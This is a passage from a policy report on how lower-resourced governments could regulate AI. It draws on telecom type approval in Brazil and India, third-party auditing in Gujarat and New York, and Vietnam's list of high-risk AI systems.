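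Inspectors go where they expect to find unapproved goods, so the 68% is not an estimate of how much of all telecom equipment in Brazil is illegal. The spread of pirate TV boxes, which stream pay television without a subscription, is a better sign of how much gets past inspectors. In August 2025 Anatel warned that malware had infected more than 1.8 million of these boxes in Brazil.

Much of the inspection work needs little engineering. At the port of Itapoá in July 2025, inspectors used a spectrum analyser, which shows the frequencies a device transmits on, and found that every toy they checked was transmitting outside the approved bands. At a factory in Bahia, inspectors sealed 56,000 speakers and headphones after finding false codes and altered labels. Importers have also put genuine labels on unapproved goods, taken products apart to ship them in pieces, and misdescribed them on customs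 forms.

### 17,089 codes, 3,678 of them valid

Online sales were harder to police because the large platforms carry too many listings for inspectors to read. Anatel built a program, Regulatron, that collects listings and compares them with the agency's database of approved products. It has checked 23,062 listings since 2024. Of these, 17,089 displayed an approval code, but only 3,678 of those had a valid one. The codes on the other 13,411, or 58% of all listings checked, did not match an approved product in the database.

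The rule only required sellers to display a code, and it had become a formality. False codes were easy to detect, since a computer can check one in a fraction of a second, but Anatel had difficulty getting the platforms to check codes before they published a listing.

The platforms argued that they only connected buyers with sellers and were not responsible for what the sellers posted. Government lawyers rejected this in a legal opinion, finding that the regulator could hold Mercado Livre, Latin America's largest online marketplace, responsible for its active part in the sales (Anatel, 2021). In June 2024 Anatel reported that 51.52% of phone listings on Amazon and 42.86% on Mercado Livre were for unapproved models (E-Commerce Update, *Anatel releases list of e-commerce sites with ads for illegal cell phones*). On the same day, the agency gave marketplaces 15 days to require a code in every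 phone listing and to set up a way to validate it, according to the law firm Azevedo Sette Advogados (2024).

Sanches, citing Anatel's own annual report, says this order significantly reduced the supply of unapproved phones. This can be true despite Regulatron's poor results, because those results cover other telecom products as well as phones.

In May 2025 inspectors found 3,296 unapproved products in the warehouses of Amazon, Mercado Livre and Shopee, and Anatel imposed more than R$7 million in fines, nearly all on Mercado Livre. An article circulated that August by the electronics industry association Abinee (2025) reports that two fines on Mercado Livre, of R$5.4 million and R$1.3 million, were still under administrative review. Amazon said it had received no official notice of any fine over irregular phones.

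Brazil's Supreme Court widened the platforms' liability in June 2025, and on 1 August Anatel made marketplaces jointly responsible with sellers for unapproved products. Yet in June 2026, two years after the order that gave the platforms 15 days to comply, Anatel was still asking for codes in phone listings. According to TeleSíntese's *Anatel e marketplaces firmam compromisso para eliminar venda de minicelulares irregulares* (2026), the platforms promised to consider ways of blocking listings with missing, false or borrowed codes. They also agreed to stop selling unapproved miniature phones, and Anatel plans to rank the platforms by compliance.

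A regulator of AI should expect a similar fight with app stores and cloud marketplaces if it wants them to check registration numbers. It would be better to make these checks a legal duty before the first number is issued.

### Who checks the laboratories?

Anatel's seizures show that many companies avoid type approval, but they are little evidence of whether approved products deserved approval. If a certifier approved a dangerous charger, inspectors who looked up its code would find it valid. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Brazil*, the August 2025 rules introduced penalties for offences including fraud in certification. Anatel's activity report for the year to November 2025 describes fines on marketplaces but no case against a laboratory or certifier. That could mean that the laboratories and certifiers all did honest work, or that nobody checked.

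Regulators can check approvals by buying approved products in shops and testing them again. In 2023 the French radio agency ANFR did this with 141 phones and found that one, Apple's iPhone 12, exceeded the limit on how much radio energy the body may absorb from a phone held in the hand. The agency measured 5.74 watts per kilogram, and the limit is 4. Apple disputed the result and pointed to other laboratories that had found the phone compliant. France suspended sales anyway, and Apple changed the phone's software for the French market.

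France could act quickly because the limit was a number and the agency had a standard way of measuring it, though a large company still disputed the method. A middle-income country could do the same on a modest budget by having a second laboratory repeat a few dozen tests a year and dropping laboratories whose results are regularly wrong. Retesting would also make the other laboratories more careful.

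### India: the duty came before the laboratories

Under India's Mandatory Testing and Certification of Telecommunication Equipment (MTCTE) scheme, no one may sell or use listed equipment without a certificate. A foreign manufacturer has to apply through an authorised Indian representative, which gives the government someone to pursue if the product fails. The certificate covers safety, radio emissions, effects on the network and compliance with technical standards. The Department of Telecommunications, which runs the scheme, says the certificate does not guarantee quality or reliability.

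The government introduced the duty in phases. The third and fourth, which covered 44 types of product, were due to become mandatory on 1 July 2022. Operators and manufacturers warned that there were too few independent laboratories to test 4G and 5G equipment, and that the deadline would endanger the launch of 5G. The government gave them another year, according to Das Gupta's *DoT extends 4G, 5G mandatory equipment testing deadline by 1 year*.

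By 2023 India had designated 62 testing and certification laboratories, and some officials had lost patience with the delays. "If every time extensions are sought, we will never be able to implement this," one told Communications Today. The government still granted more extensions. *DoT extends timelines to implement MTCTE* reports that it moved the start date to October 2023 for 32 of the products and to January 2024 for the other 12, which include mobile base stations and optical fibre cable. The Department of Telecommunications (2023) later moved the dates again, to January 2024 for the 32 products and April 2024 for the 12. The two groups therefore started 18 and 21 months late.

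India also reduced the need for its own laboratories by accepting test reports from accredited foreign ones. At the end of 2025 it extended this acceptance until 30 June 2026 for base stations, SIM cards and some other equipment, according to Eleos Compliance's *India TEC Extends Acceptance Period for ILAC Test Reports Under MTCTE* (2026). Laboratories in countries that border India, including China, do not qualify. This exclusion is based on trust between governments, since the excluded laboratories may be as competent as those India accepts.

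Eleos Compliance's *India TEC Extends MTCTE Generic Exemptions for Multiple Equipment Types* (2026) describes an exemption, also extended to 30 June 2026, that let makers of a broad range of radio, satellite and network equipment apply for certificates without submitting any test reports. The government therefore got little more than a register entry for that equipment.

Security testing has gone more slowly than radio and safety testing. India has extended its interim security certification scheme by another year and cut the fees that laboratories pay to apply, according to TelecomLive's *Centre extends telecom equipment security certification scheme by one year*. Operators have asked India to exempt equipment that already holds an international security certificate. Rediff's *DoT Extends Broadband Gear Testing Deadline* reports that a government spokesperson denied that tests were postponed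 because foreign manufacturers objected.

The difference may have a technical cause. A laboratory can measure whether a router's signal is too strong, but it can't establish that the router is secure, because it can only look for known weaknesses and someone may find a new one the following week. Testing an AI system is usually more like testing a router's security than measuring its signal.

### Nigeria: 5.2 million lines at 200,000 naira each

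The largest telecom penalty in Africa was for breaking a rule that officials could enforce by counting improperly registered phone lines. Nigeria requires mobile operators to register the owner of every SIM card and fines them 200,000 naira for each line they leave active without proper registration. In 2015 the Nigerian Communications Commission ordered operators to disconnect such lines, and it found that MTN, the country's largest operator, had left about 5.2 million active.

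The commission fined MTN 200,000 naira for each of 5.2 million lines, a total of 1.04 trillion naira, or about US$5.2 billion at the official exchange rate. The head of MTN's parent company resigned within weeks. The commission cut the fine to 780 billion naira in December 2015, and in June 2016 the government and MTN settled on 330 billion, payable over three years. MTN finished paying in 2019.

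The settlement was 32% of the original fine, or about 63,000 naira per line. So a company can bargain a fine down substantially even when it has no room to dispute the facts. But MTN disconnected the lines and paid a sum too large for any company to treat as a routine expense.

Counting worked because operators held a record for each line and the commission could see which were missing or incomplete. Counting would not have detected a complete record in a false name, and Nigerian street traders have sold SIM cards already registered to somebody else.

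An AI law could include duties of this kind, such as requiring employers to tell every rejected applicant that software ranked them. If an employer's records show 20,000 rejections and 12,000 notices, an inspector can multiply the 8,000 missing notices by the fine for each one without knowing anything about machine learning. The notices would not make the software fairer, but applicants would know whom to complain about.

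### Kenya: control at the moment of connection

In 2012 Kenya's telecom regulator had mobile operators disconnect about 1.9 million counterfeit phones that were already in the country. Every phone sends the network an identification number when it connects. The operators checked these numbers against an international list and switched off phones that were not on it. As with Brazil's approval codes, a counterfeiter could get past the check by copying a genuine number.

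Brazil has tried something similar against pirate TV boxes. In the first ten months of 2025, Anatel ran 91 operations to block the internet addresses that the boxes depend on. Blocking can disable a device already in someone's home, but it needs constant work because the people who run the service can move it to new addresses.

Both methods matter for AI because most AI tools reach their users over a network and never pass through a port of entry. But they suit products whose connections are easy to recognise. A regulator that blocked a large cloud company's addresses to stop one hiring tool would also cut off hospitals and shops that use the same company.

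### Would type approval work for a hiring tool?

Delegation worked for phones and routers because the limits were numerical, any competent laboratory could repeat the tests, the products changed little after approval, and most of them arrived through ports of entry. The last two conditions would not hold for a tool that ranks applicants for supermarket jobs if it runs on a server abroad and its provider updates it every month.

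A country can set a numerical limit for such a tool, such as requiring it to shortlist women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, a rule of thumb that US regulators have used since 1978. A laboratory could submit each of 500 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. If the tool shortlisted 150 of the CVs with men's names and 110 of those with women's names, the ratio would be 73% and the tool would fail.

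But the limit would cover only a small part of what matters. A tool that chose applicants at random would pass easily, and so would one that rejected everyone over 50. The limit on a phone's signal relates directly to the harm it is meant to prevent, heating of the body. Testing whether a hiring tool picks good workers would mean following the people it chose for perhaps six months, and the provider would have updated the tool six times in that period.

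The CV test is easy to repeat as long as the tool and its settings stay the same. But if the tool uses a large language model, it may score the same CV differently on two runs, so the laboratory would have to run the test several times and agree in advance how to average the results. The laboratory would also have to choose which employer's settings to test. One supermarket may invite the top 10% of applicants to an interview and another the top 40%, and a tool that passes at 40% may fail at 10%.

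The monthly updates are a bigger problem. An Indian telecom certificate lasts ten years, and the holder may declare that a minor software change has not affected compliance. On the same terms, a hiring tool would go through about 120 versions under one certificate, and the laboratory might have tested only the first. The EU requires reassessment after a substantial change, but it also relies on the provider to recognise such a change.

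AI software is easier to retest than telecom equipment. Testing a phone's signal takes a physical sample and a specially equipped room, while a computer can run 1,000 CVs through a hiring tool overnight. A regulator could therefore require every update to pass the certifier's test before the provider releases it. The certifier would have to keep the CVs secret and replace some of them regularly, or the provider could adjust the tool to pass. The regulator's own analyst could run a different set of CVs twice a year to check on the certifier.

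Customs operations accounted for 71% of the goods Brazil removed, but the hiring tool will not pass through customs. As with other foreign providers, the regulator can act on the local customer, in this case the employer. The law could forbid employers to use a tool without a valid approval number and require them to print the number in job advertisements, where applicants and rival providers can check it. Brazil's 13,411 bad codes show that the checks have to be automatic. These rules would not cover a manager who pastes CVs into a general chatbot.

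Type approval would thus work for a few specific faults in a hiring tool, if the law defined them numerically and tied each approval to a single version. It would not show that the tool is good at hiring. India's government acknowledges a similar limit to its telecom certificate on the scheme's web page.

### Standards and certifiers for AI in late 2026

A laboratory needs a standard to test against, and for AI the most important standards are unfinished. Their lateness was one of the EU's main reasons for postponing its duties for high-risk AI in July 2026. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covers the provider's quality management. The AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the later standards will probably explain how to measure and report errors without setting a maximum error rate. A certifier would still have to judge whether an error rate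 was acceptable, a judgment telecom laboratories rarely have to make.

The best-known finished standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to control its AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that a certificate covers these processes and documents, not the behaviour of any system in use. The lender whose model refuses 30% of reliable market traders could hold one if it assessed its risks on schedule and kept records. The certificate has some value because a company without such procedures is more likely to miss a fault, but a regulator should not accept it in place of a test.

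ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Bodies that certify products follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for notified bodies under the AI Act, because their work includes examining a system's technical documentation. Accreditation to certify AI management systems therefore does not show that a firm can assess an AI product, and a ministry drawing up a list of approved assessors could easily miss the difference.

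Few middle-income countries have certifiers of either kind. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, almost all the accreditation bodies active in ISO/IEC 42001 are in rich countries, as are the certifiers they accredit and the organisations that hold certificates. India's accreditation body has only recently begun to adapt its framework. By contrast, a 2024 government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, 84 of them specialists. Such counts can overstate an industry's capacity. In an earlier survey of people who described themselves as working in algorithm auditing, only 37% had ever taken part in an audit.

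European law leaves most hiring, credit and examination systems to self-assessment, so it will not create many certifiers that middle-income countries can use. A country that requires outside assessment of these systems will have to develop most of the certifiers itself, as India had to do with telecom laboratories.

India's experience suggests that a law could make certification compulsory for a type of system a fixed time after the regulator has designated, say, three laboratories that can test it. Until then the regulator could require a published self-assessment, which at least would not look like a certificate. Companies would have less reason to ask for repeated extensions, and nobody would have to certify equipment or software that no laboratory had examined.

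## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they assess

A country can also require firms to hire an auditor. Private auditors cost the state little, and governments already use them to check pollution, data protection and hiring software. But the firm usually selects the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. Auditors therefore risk losing a client if they report a serious fault, and they attract more clients if they are known to be lenient.

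This conflict of interest is a different problem from incompetence. Accreditation can confirm that an auditor knows how to test a scoring model, but not that the auditor will report a result the client dislikes. An incompetent auditor should make some mistakes that hurt the client, whereas an auditor who wants to keep the client nearly always errs in its favor. The German certifier that missed the fraud at PIP, the breast implant maker, had an official designation, but PIP had chosen it and paid its fees.

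### Gujarat: readings just below the limit

The best evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, where the same four economists also tested extra factory inspections. Since 1996 the Indian state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Plants in the study had to hire a private audit firm, which measured their pollution in three seasons and reported to both the plant and the state regulator.

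Gujarat had strict rules on competence. Audit teams needed four members with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified them every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

Low audit prices suggested that the rules weren't working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly US$480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

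Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
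- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

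Late in the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some of the plants still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, a cluster that careless measurement would not produce. The colleges had 19% of their readings in that range.

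Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at plants under the new one. These firms knew how to measure pollution at both groups of plants, so the difference almost certainly came from their incentives.

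Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its costly penalties for extreme polluters. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up. An AI regulator with no power to suspend a model might get equally honest reports and see no change in the models.

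### Which parts would work for AI?

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not test it separately. They doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, since auditors whom nobody checked could have kept the extra money. A ministry that copies only the random assignment can't count on the same result, because plants could still bribe their assigned auditors.

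The package cost about US$1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at US$7,300, though that figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Pollution measurements are also fairly easy to repeat, since a chemist can return to the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable reading. An AI test can be even easier to repeat if the auditor has kept the exact model, settings and data. An analyst who reruns a test on a simple scoring model should get exactly the same figure.

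But getting the same figure from a rerun shows only that the auditor did not invent the result. The lender described earlier reported an error rate of 5.3%, and a rerun would produce 5.3% again. The fault was in the sample of past borrowers, only one in 20 of whom was a market trader. To find it, the analyst would have to test the model on a new sample that matched current applicants, which takes longer and requires access to the lender's records.

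Random assignment may also be harder for AI. An auditor can spend weeks learning how a bank's systems fit together, and a new auditor each year would have to start again. For markets like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Providers will object to showing trade secrets to an auditor they did not choose, but the regulator can require auditors to keep them confidential and let providers reject auditors who work for a competitor.

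### Nigeria: 317 licensed firms and 8,155 returns

Nigeria uses private auditors on a large scale for data protection. *Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria* (2026), a client note from the law firm Templars, explains who must file a yearly audit return. The top tier includes national banks, telecom companies, insurers and any organisation that handles the data of more than 5,000 people within six months. The second tier includes ministries, universities, larger hospitals and organisations that handle the data of more than 1,000 people.

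These organisations file their returns through a licensed data protection compliance organisation, a private firm that acts on their behalf. The returns cover governance, security, risk evaluation, transfers of data abroad and the use of outside processors. By February 2026 the Data Protection Commission had licensed 317 of these firms and received about 8,155 returns, according to Osuagwu. That is an average of about 26 per firm over the life of the scheme.

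A client that wants an easy audit therefore has 317 firms to choose from. It may also be able to buy advice and an audit from the same firm. Templars, a licensed firm, offers help with returns and with "other data protection needs". Buying both services from one firm is convenient for a small organisation, but the firm may end up judging a privacy policy it wrote. It is unclear whether Nigeria's rules forbid a licensed firm from auditing a client it has advised. In the United States, a 2002 law bars auditors of listed companies from selling those companies certain other services.

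An organisation that fails to file a return risks a fine of 10 million naira (about US$7,000) or 2% of its annual gross revenue, whichever is greater. In compliance notices sent to 1,368 organisations in August 2025, the commission also demanded proof that they had filed a return for 2024, according to Jones Day's *Nigeria Launches Investigations into Noncompliance with Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023*.

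A bank whose auditor had copied the previous year's answers could supply that proof as easily as one that had been carefully audited. Chasing missing returns is a sensible start when so many organisations don't file, but it gives auditors no reason to expect that anyone will read what they write.

There seems to be no published case in which the commission rejected a return or withdrew an auditor's licence. Osuagwu reports 11 significant enforcement actions, all of which followed investigations into data breaches. If even 1% of the returns were seriously wrong, the commission would have had about 80 to reject. It could learn a lot by visiting 50 randomly chosen organisations and checking their returns against what it found.

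### Kenya: the cost of an accredited auditor

Kenya's data protection office also accredits private auditors. It planned to audit or inspect 20 private organisations in 2024/25 but reached only 15 because some organisations could not afford the accredited auditors, according to its annual report, published by the Office of the Auditor-General.

This explanation suggests that private auditors did some of the 46 audits and inspections the office counted that year. If so, the office's own inspectors visited fewer than 46 organisations. The office reported that it had already accredited some auditors, although the rules for accrediting them were still in draft.

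An organisation that can avoid an audit by saying it cannot afford one has an obvious reason to say so. A central pool like Gujarat's would remove that excuse. If an audit cost KSh 500,000 (an invented figure), 20 audits would cost KSh 10 million. Spreading this over the 6,965 certificates the office issued that year would add about KSh 1,400 to each registration fee. The office could then choose which organisations to audit and who audits them.

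### New York: audits that employers can keep to themselves

New York City provides direct evidence on paid auditors of AI. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by race and sex, and to publish a summary on their websites.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. American regulators' 80% rule of thumb corresponds to a ratio of 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software unless doing so broke another law.

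In late 2023, 155 students searched for these audits at 391 employers for Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). The study found published audits for 18 of the employers, or about 5%. Galdon Clavell and Magaard present this as a share of the employers covered by the law, but nobody knows how many of the 391 it covered. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to need an audit. Two companies can use the same program, and only one of them may have to audit it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

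In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The clients' lawyers may have advised this, because a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fine is at most US$1,500 per violation per day. One employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 and then removed it.

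An employer in New York can benefit from choosing and paying its auditor even if the auditor is honest, because the employer can withhold a bad result. In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as the plant. New York employers don't have to send their audits to the city, and the city keeps no public collection of them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours building such a collection for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116 audits published by early November 2024, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less reassuring than the earlier study's result, though one low ratio is enough to put an audit in that 53%.

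Only 11 auditors produced these audits, and three of them wrote more than half of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues found both 2023 and 2024 versions of 13 reports, and almost all of the 13 employers or software vendors had kept the same auditor. This shows how much repeat business an auditor stands to lose, but it does not prove that the auditors were lenient, since clients may have stayed because changing auditors takes time and money.

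The law lets auditors use test data when they have too few real applicants for a statistically sound result. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits measured that function rather than the hiring software. Most audits of real applicants were missing the race or sex of some of the people the software had assessed.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and found no agreement on what makes an auditor independent. Some auditors also gave advice, and many audited companies they already worked with. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit. One auditor said of the data, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said they would never do it. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because half of Americans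 are.

Some of the auditors interviewed also said that the law had made their clients document their AI systems and discuss the risks for the first time, which is the best argument for keeping such audits. Like any documentation requirement, this one helps most in companies that already care about the result.

### New York's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT services company. Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, so they have little reason to complain.

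In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department struggled to identify violations when employers disclosed nothing.

The department also missed problems at companies it had examined. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of them concerning the independence of auditors, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and wrote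 about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

New York has far more money and technical expertise than most middle-income countries, so a shortage of specialists in the city can't be the main reason for these results. The law left employers to decide whether it applied to them, and the department seldom checked. A poorer country could avoid the first mistake at no cost by listing the types of software that need an audit. It could also require auditors to send every report to the regulator on the day the client receives it.

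### Re-examining 20 reports out of 400

A small regulator can't repeat every audit, but it can repeat a random sample, so that every auditor worries about being checked. Suppose 20 licensed auditors each produce 20 reports a year on high-risk AI systems, 400 in total. The regulator has five technical staff and re-examines a random 5% of the reports, which is 20 a year. If each takes six staff-weeks, this uses 120 of the 200 staff-weeks available for such work.

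If an auditor falsifies ten reports in a year and each has a 5% chance of being drawn, the chance that the regulator draws none of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The regulator thus has about a 40% chance of drawing at least one false report that year. If the auditor does the same for three years, the chance rises to almost 80%.

If the analysts recognise only half of the false reports they examine, the yearly chance of catching the auditor falls to about 22%. Better analysts, or more of them, would raise that chance. To match Gujarat's re-examination rate of 20%, the regulator would have to re-examine 80 reports a year, which would take 12 analysts.

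Whether a 40% chance of being caught deters the auditor depends on the penalty. Suppose the auditor gains US$2,000 from each of ten false reports, or US$20,000 in total, by skipping the tests and keeping clients who might have left. If the only penalty is to refund the US$5,000 fee for each false report the regulator finds, the auditor can expect to lose about US$2,500 a year and still come out about US$17,500 ahead.

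Suppose an auditor makes a profit of US$30,000 a year from honest work and would lose its licence for five years if caught falsifying a report. Being caught would cost it US$150,000. With a 40% chance of being caught, the expected loss is US$60,000, three times the gain from falsifying. With a 22% chance, the expected loss is US$33,000, which is still more than the gain.

These figures assume that the regulator will withdraw the licence. If auditors believe it would withdraw only one licence in ten such cases, the expected loss falls from US$60,000 to US$6,000, and falsifying pays again. Gujarat's regulator had the power to revoke an auditor's certificate throughout the years when auditors there were inventing readings.

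A regulator will hesitate partly because honest auditors make mistakes too. It can re-examine five more reports from any auditor whose work fails the first check. If the auditor falsified ten of its 20 reports, the analysts have about an 82% chance of finding at least two more false reports among those five, assuming they recognise the false ones. An honest auditor with only one other mistaken report could fail at most one of these extra checks. The checks would take 30 weeks, which the five analysts can spare.

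The threat of losing a licence has little effect on an auditor that plans to leave the business anyway. The regulator could require each auditor to pay a deposit when it gets its licence, and keep the deposit if it finds that the auditor filed a false report. The threat is also weak if there are very few auditors. A country with three licensed auditors would lose a third of its auditing capacity by closing one, and the other two would know it. The regulator could instead ban the auditor from taking new clients for a year and publish the reason, so the auditor would still lose business.

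## Narrow scope: regulating fewer systems

A regulator that can re-examine 20 audit reports a year would check half of them if the law produced 40, but only 5% if it produced 400. Registrations, impact assessments and approvals are also easier to check when there are fewer of them. A government with few reviewers can therefore apply its strictest duties to fewer systems, as Vietnam has done, but this risks leaving out the systems that do the most harm.

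### Four ways to narrow a duty

The government can regulate only a closed list of uses, such as marking examinations, and exempt everything else. A firm can avoid regulation by describing its product differently or changing it just enough that it no longer fits the entry on the list.

Lawmakers can instead set a threshold based on size or reach, such as the number of users. Firms usually count their own users, so a provider with 60,000 users could sell one model under two names and report 30,000 for each. A threshold also ignores how serious the harm is. An app that tells 400 parents the wrong dose of a child's medicine would fall below most thresholds.

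A third option is to cover only public-sector systems, as Canada does with its Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This exempts private lenders and employers. Lawmakers decide which public bodies must comply, and those bodies then decide which of their systems are covered. An agency could avoid assessment by paying a company for a list of people suspected of benefit fraud instead of running the software itself.

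Finally, a buyer or funder can attach conditions to its payments, such as an independent test before the last one. It can set these conditions contract by contract, without a new law. A supplier can avoid them by finding a customer who asks for less.

### What Vietnam put on its list

Vietnam chose a closed list and added thresholds to a few entries. The Prime Minister's Decision 33 lists 46 types of high-risk system: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic affairs and religion, three in education, two in healthcare, two in banking and one in court proceedings.

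Twenty-five of the transport entries concern aviation, which is more than half of the whole list. One entry covers software that assigns aircraft to parking stands, and another covers software that determines how much fuel to load. The EU's AI Act largely leaves AI in vehicles, drones and airport security equipment to older safety laws for those products.

Only six of the 46 types need a certificate from an outside body. Four are in ethnic affairs and religion, including systems that make final decisions on benefits and systems that classify people by ethnicity or belief for administrative purposes. The other two are surgical robots that adjust their own settings without a health worker's confirmation, and large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases.

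Vietnam's list omits several uses that the EU treats as high-risk. It has no employment entries, so the high-risk duties do not apply to software that rejects job applicants or selects workers for dismissal. It also leaves out the pricing of life and health insurance, migration and border control, and most police uses apart from automatic enforcement at transport hubs and major public infrastructure. The healthcare entries include surgery but not diagnosis, which the EU covers mostly through its medical device law.

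A general welfare system like the one in Telangana might be exempt. One entry covers systems that stop benefits on suspicion of fraud, and its wording could fit any benefit, but it appears under ethnic affairs and religion.

The conditions in each entry narrow the list further. In 33 of the 46 entries, the system counts as high-risk only if no person checks or approves what it does. The entry on lending covers a model only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves that decision, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the central bank.

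The lender whose model refuses 30% of reliable market traders could avoid this entry by having an officer approve each decision. It might fall outside the entry even without that step, because market traders usually borrow small sums. The entry may therefore exclude loans to the people the model treats worst.

### How the list was drawn up

The science ministry published a draft list on 4 February 2026. According to MLex's *Vietnam releases draft list of high-risk AI systems under AI law* (2026), it covered sectors including energy, telecommunications and insurance. The final list has none of these three sectors. LuatVietnam's *AI applications with great social impacts to face stricter oversight* describes a draft that also included employment, medical diagnosis and a group for systems with large-scale impacts, such as those used in two or more provinces or by more than 50,000 people.

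Several ministries wrote numerical conditions into the draft decree. The public had six days to comment on it, including a weekend, according to BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies. In a letter dated 20 May, published as BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), five American business groups asked the Prime Minister to remove all the numerical conditions. The groups also argued that a system that only supports a human decision should generally not be considered high-risk.

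Six weeks later the final list came out without the 50,000-user test, and most of its entries excluded systems whose output a person checks. Lobbying may not fully explain these changes. By March the ministry had already included the degree of automation and human control among its five criteria, according to VietnamPlus. Some thresholds also remained, such as one that limits an entry on take-off and landing slots to international airports with more than five million passengers a year.

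The business groups got some of what they wanted on timing. They had asked that new systems, which then had no grace period, be given 18 to 24 months from the law's start to comply. Decision 33 gives new systems launched by mid-February 2027 until 1 March 2027, a year after the law took effect. Older systems in healthcare, education and finance have until 1 September 2027, so a bank that launched a lending model on 14 August 2026 has a deadline six months later than one that launched its model the next day.

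The list probably has so many aviation entries because of which officials contributed most to the draft, rather than because they judged airports to be the main source of danger from AI in Vietnam. Dias recommends starting with a national assessment of AI risks and giving priority to high-impact uses. That approach could justify a list quite unlike the EU's, and Vietnam's entries on ethnic policy may be a good example of a local priority. But it seems less likely to produce a list that includes aircraft parking and omits hiring.

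### Fifty systems or two thousand

Suppose a regulator has 2,000 reviewer-hours a year, a little more than one full-time post, and a serious review takes 40 hours. That is enough time to read the file, question the provider and look closely at one test, but much less than the six weeks assumed earlier for a full examination. The regulator can review 50 systems a year. If the law covers 2,000 systems and the regulator divides its time equally among them, each gets one hour.

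Suppose 200 of the 2,000 systems have a serious fault, and each harms an average of 100 people a year, or 20,000 in total. A well-chosen list of 50 systems might include 15 of the faulty ones, each harming 500 people a year. If reviewers find 12 of those 15 and the regulator has them fixed, 6,000 fewer people are harmed each year. Spending an hour on each of the 2,000 files would have to prevent 30% of the total harm to do as well.

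Suppose the list is no better than a random draw. It then includes five faulty systems, each harming 100 people. Reviewers find four of them, which spares 400 people. One-hour readings would match that by preventing only 2% of the total harm.

A short list of regulated systems prevents more harm than a long one only if the people who write it can identify the dangerous systems, a long review finds faults that a quick one misses, and the regulator can order a fix. The first and third conditions don't depend on the reviewers' skill.

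Covering all 2,000 systems works better if harm is spread fairly evenly and the faults are easy to see. A reader can notice in an hour that a file contains no test results, or that a lender gives refused applicants nobody to complain to. A standard letter may be enough to correct either fault. But the same reader would pass the lender's tidy file with its 5.3% error rate.

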